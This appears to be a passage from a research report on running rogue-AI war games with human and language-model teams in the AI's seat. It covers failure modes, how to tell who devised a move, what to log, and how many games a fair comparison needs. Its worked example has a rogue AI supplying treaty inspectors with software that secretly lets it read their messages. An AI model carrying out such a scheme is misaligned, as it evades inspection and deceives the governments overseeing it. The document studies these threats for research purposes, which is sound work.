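Matlin calls for a safety case before a game informs policy. That requirement also applies to hybrid play, and putting a human in the red cell does not satisfy it. The table lists Matlin's five failure modes, with an interpretation of each for a rogue AI exercise.

| Failure mode | How it might look | Effect of a human in the red cell |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | An agency that already wants a new shutdown law presents it as a lesson of the game | Could make it worse, since the agency can cite both an AI and an expert |
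| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can say why the AI's escape succeeded | None, unless the adjudicator gives reasons |
| Role collapse | The AI character drifts into being a helpful assistant | Helps, if the human checks drafts against the AI's goals |
| Escalation through adjudication | The AI makes a mild threat, and the adjudicator describes a national panic | Little, though the human can object |
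| Failure of strategic imagination | Every plan is a familiar one, and the players think they have seen the full range | Helps only if the human and the model have different ideas |

Matlin thinks open-ended war games are currently best used to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. A game can expose failures, but finding none doesn't prove that a system is safe. The same reasoning suggests that experts should assess the plans hybrid red cells produce, and that policy should be based on that assessment.

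### Whose idea was it?

Suppose that several governments are negotiating a treaty on AI inspections. The AI offers to supply the software that inspectors will use, and the governments accept. The facilitator then rules that the software lets the AI read the inspectors' messages. Everyone at the table is surprised. This invented result could have come about in at least three ways:

- The model drafted the whole plan, including the hidden access, and the strategist read it out. Other teams might get similar ideas by asking a model.
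- The model suggested offering technical advice, and the strategist turned this into software with hidden access. The strategist's skill mattered most, and another player with the same model might have missed the opportunity.
- The red cell offered honest software to look cooperative, and the facilitator assumed that a superintelligence would hide something in it. The surprise came from the adjudicator's generosity, so it isn't evidence of good play by either partner.

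Comparing the drafts with the declared move will often show whether the strategist or the model came up with it. But a strategist who reads a draft about software may soon think of a better idea about software, and believe they would have thought of it anyway. A model may also propose a plan only because the strategist's summary mentioned that the inspectors had no tools.

Three checks can help:

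1. **Compare the move with the strategist's own idea.** The strategist writes this down before seeing any drafts. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes, deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation also makes people less likely to rely on it too much.
2. **Ask the model again.** After the game, someone gives the same model the same instructions ten more times, with any hint removed from the summary. If the plan keeps appearing, the model didn't need the hint.
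3. **Get a second ruling.** Another adjudicator sees only the declared move and the situation at the time. If they don't grant the hidden access, the first adjudicator probably supplied it.

Sometimes neither partner would have produced the plan alone, so it would be misleading to give the model 60% of the credit and the human 40%.

### What the log should contain

| Stage | What to record | What it can reveal |
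|---|---|---|
| Before the game | Model version and settings, full instructions, the AI's goals | Whether the instructions suggested the plan |
| Before drafting | The strategist's own idea and the summary sent to the model | Whether the strategist already had the idea or hinted at it |
| After drafting | Every draft, including any that nobody read | What the model proposed |
| Selection step | The chosen draft, all edits and a one-sentence reason | What the human changed, and why |
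| Declaration | The exact words, and which players seemed surprised | Whether the plan itself was surprising |
| Ruling | The odds, any dice roll, the reasons and anything the adjudicator added | Whether the success came from the plan, luck or generosity |

Software can save most of this automatically. In each round, the strategist writes only one idea and one reason for it, and the adjudicator writes a few lines. The strategist should give the reason before the ruling, because knowing that a move worked can change how someone explains it. The log should also include a model's explanation of its own draft, but League and Dawson caution that models can misreport their reasoning.

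The model's version matters because a company may update the model between sessions, and the update alone could prevent someone from reproducing the drafts later.

Epstein cites Downes-Martin's view that the reasoning behind decisions is more worth keeping than the decisions themselves. Epstein also recommends stating how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Readers should know, for example, if a hybrid team seemed brilliant because of two generous rulings. One published finding from the Hugging Face exercise depended on only 15 rulings.

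### The missing experiment

A blind comparison of human-only, model-only and hybrid players in the AI seat could work as follows:

1. The organizers fix the scenario, the AI's goals, the length of each round and the rules for adjudication. They also write down every safeguard they expect the human characters to use.
2. They recruit experienced strategists and randomly assign each one to play alone or with a model. Otherwise, the better players might all choose the same arrangement.
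3. For model-only play, people with similar experience write the instructions in advance and then have no further say.
4. All communication with the AI seat is in writing, with the same minimum delay before each reply. Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe could run all three versions.
5. Nobody takes part in more than one game, and neither the other players nor the adjudicator know who or what is playing the AI.
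6. An editor puts the declared moves into a standard format. Three expert judges then read each game without knowing who played.

The judges would rate how feasible and original the AI's strategy was and how well the player stayed in role. For the main result, a game could count as a success if at least two judges agree that the AI found a workable strategy that the listed safeguards would not have stopped. The judges should also guess who played the AI. If they are usually right, their expectations about the players may have influenced their ratings.

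Written play prevents the strategist from reading faces or bluffing in person, so the experiment could underestimate what a human adds in a face-to-face game.

Now suppose that human-only teams succeed in 50% of games and hybrid teams in 75%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p, the number of games needed in each group is approximately:

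n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.75 and p = 0.625, the numerator is about 3.60 and the denominator is 0.0625. The result is 57.6, which rounds up to 58 games per group.

An experiment with three groups would need 174 games. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 in four years, and at that rate the experiment would take about 16 years. With 12 seats per game, as in Adler's session, it would also need about 2,000 players. If the researchers compared all three pairs of groups and lowered the 5% significance threshold to account for the multiple comparisons, they would need about 78 games per group.

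A smaller experiment would probably miss the difference. Dividing 43 games among three groups gives about 14 each, and groups of that size would reveal a gap between 50% and 75% only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a gap between 50% and 60% takes about 388 games per group.

### Cheaper designs

Researchers could stop a game at an interesting moment, give the same situation to each kind of player and have experts rate the resulting moves without knowing who made them. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups' average ratings would take about 63 independent moves per group. At half an hour each, those moves would take the red cell about 32 hours, compared with 290 hours for 58 five-hour games, and no other players would be needed.

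This calculation works only if the moves are independent. Ten moves by the same strategist tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than ten moves by different people. If the correlation between ratings of one strategist's moves is 0.2, the required number of moves per group rises from 63 to about 176, or 18 strategists with ten moves each. Epstein similarly calculated uncertainty from the nine games instead of treating the 378 actions as unrelated.

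Researchers can also learn little about long-term planning from single moves. Offering free software to inspectors may look pointless in round two but decide the game in round six. Asking each player for a move and a short plan for the next three rounds would help, although it wouldn't show how players adapt when the plan goes wrong.

Researchers can replay a game's rulings by giving the logged moves to several adjudicators, as Epstein did. This takes little work, but the players can't react to the new rulings. In a real game, a failed escape attempt in round three would change what they did afterwards.

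**Simplifying the adjudication.** *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies and points out that designers can choose separately how much freedom to give players and adjudicators. Games with free-form moves but fixed rules for the outcome are easier to evaluate and repeat. A rogue AI game could let players negotiate freely, then settle the round with a vote on whether to suspend the AI. This would test persuasion well but leave out plans that the rules didn't anticipate.

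League and Dawson note that all-model games can produce hundreds of runs in hours. If models filled every seat outside the red cell, researchers could easily reach 58 games with a model-only red cell, and games with a hybrid or human-only red cell would each need just one person. But the experiment would then measure how well each red cell deceives and outmaneuvers language models. A strategist who is good at noticing when the person playing chief of staff is nervous could not use that skill.
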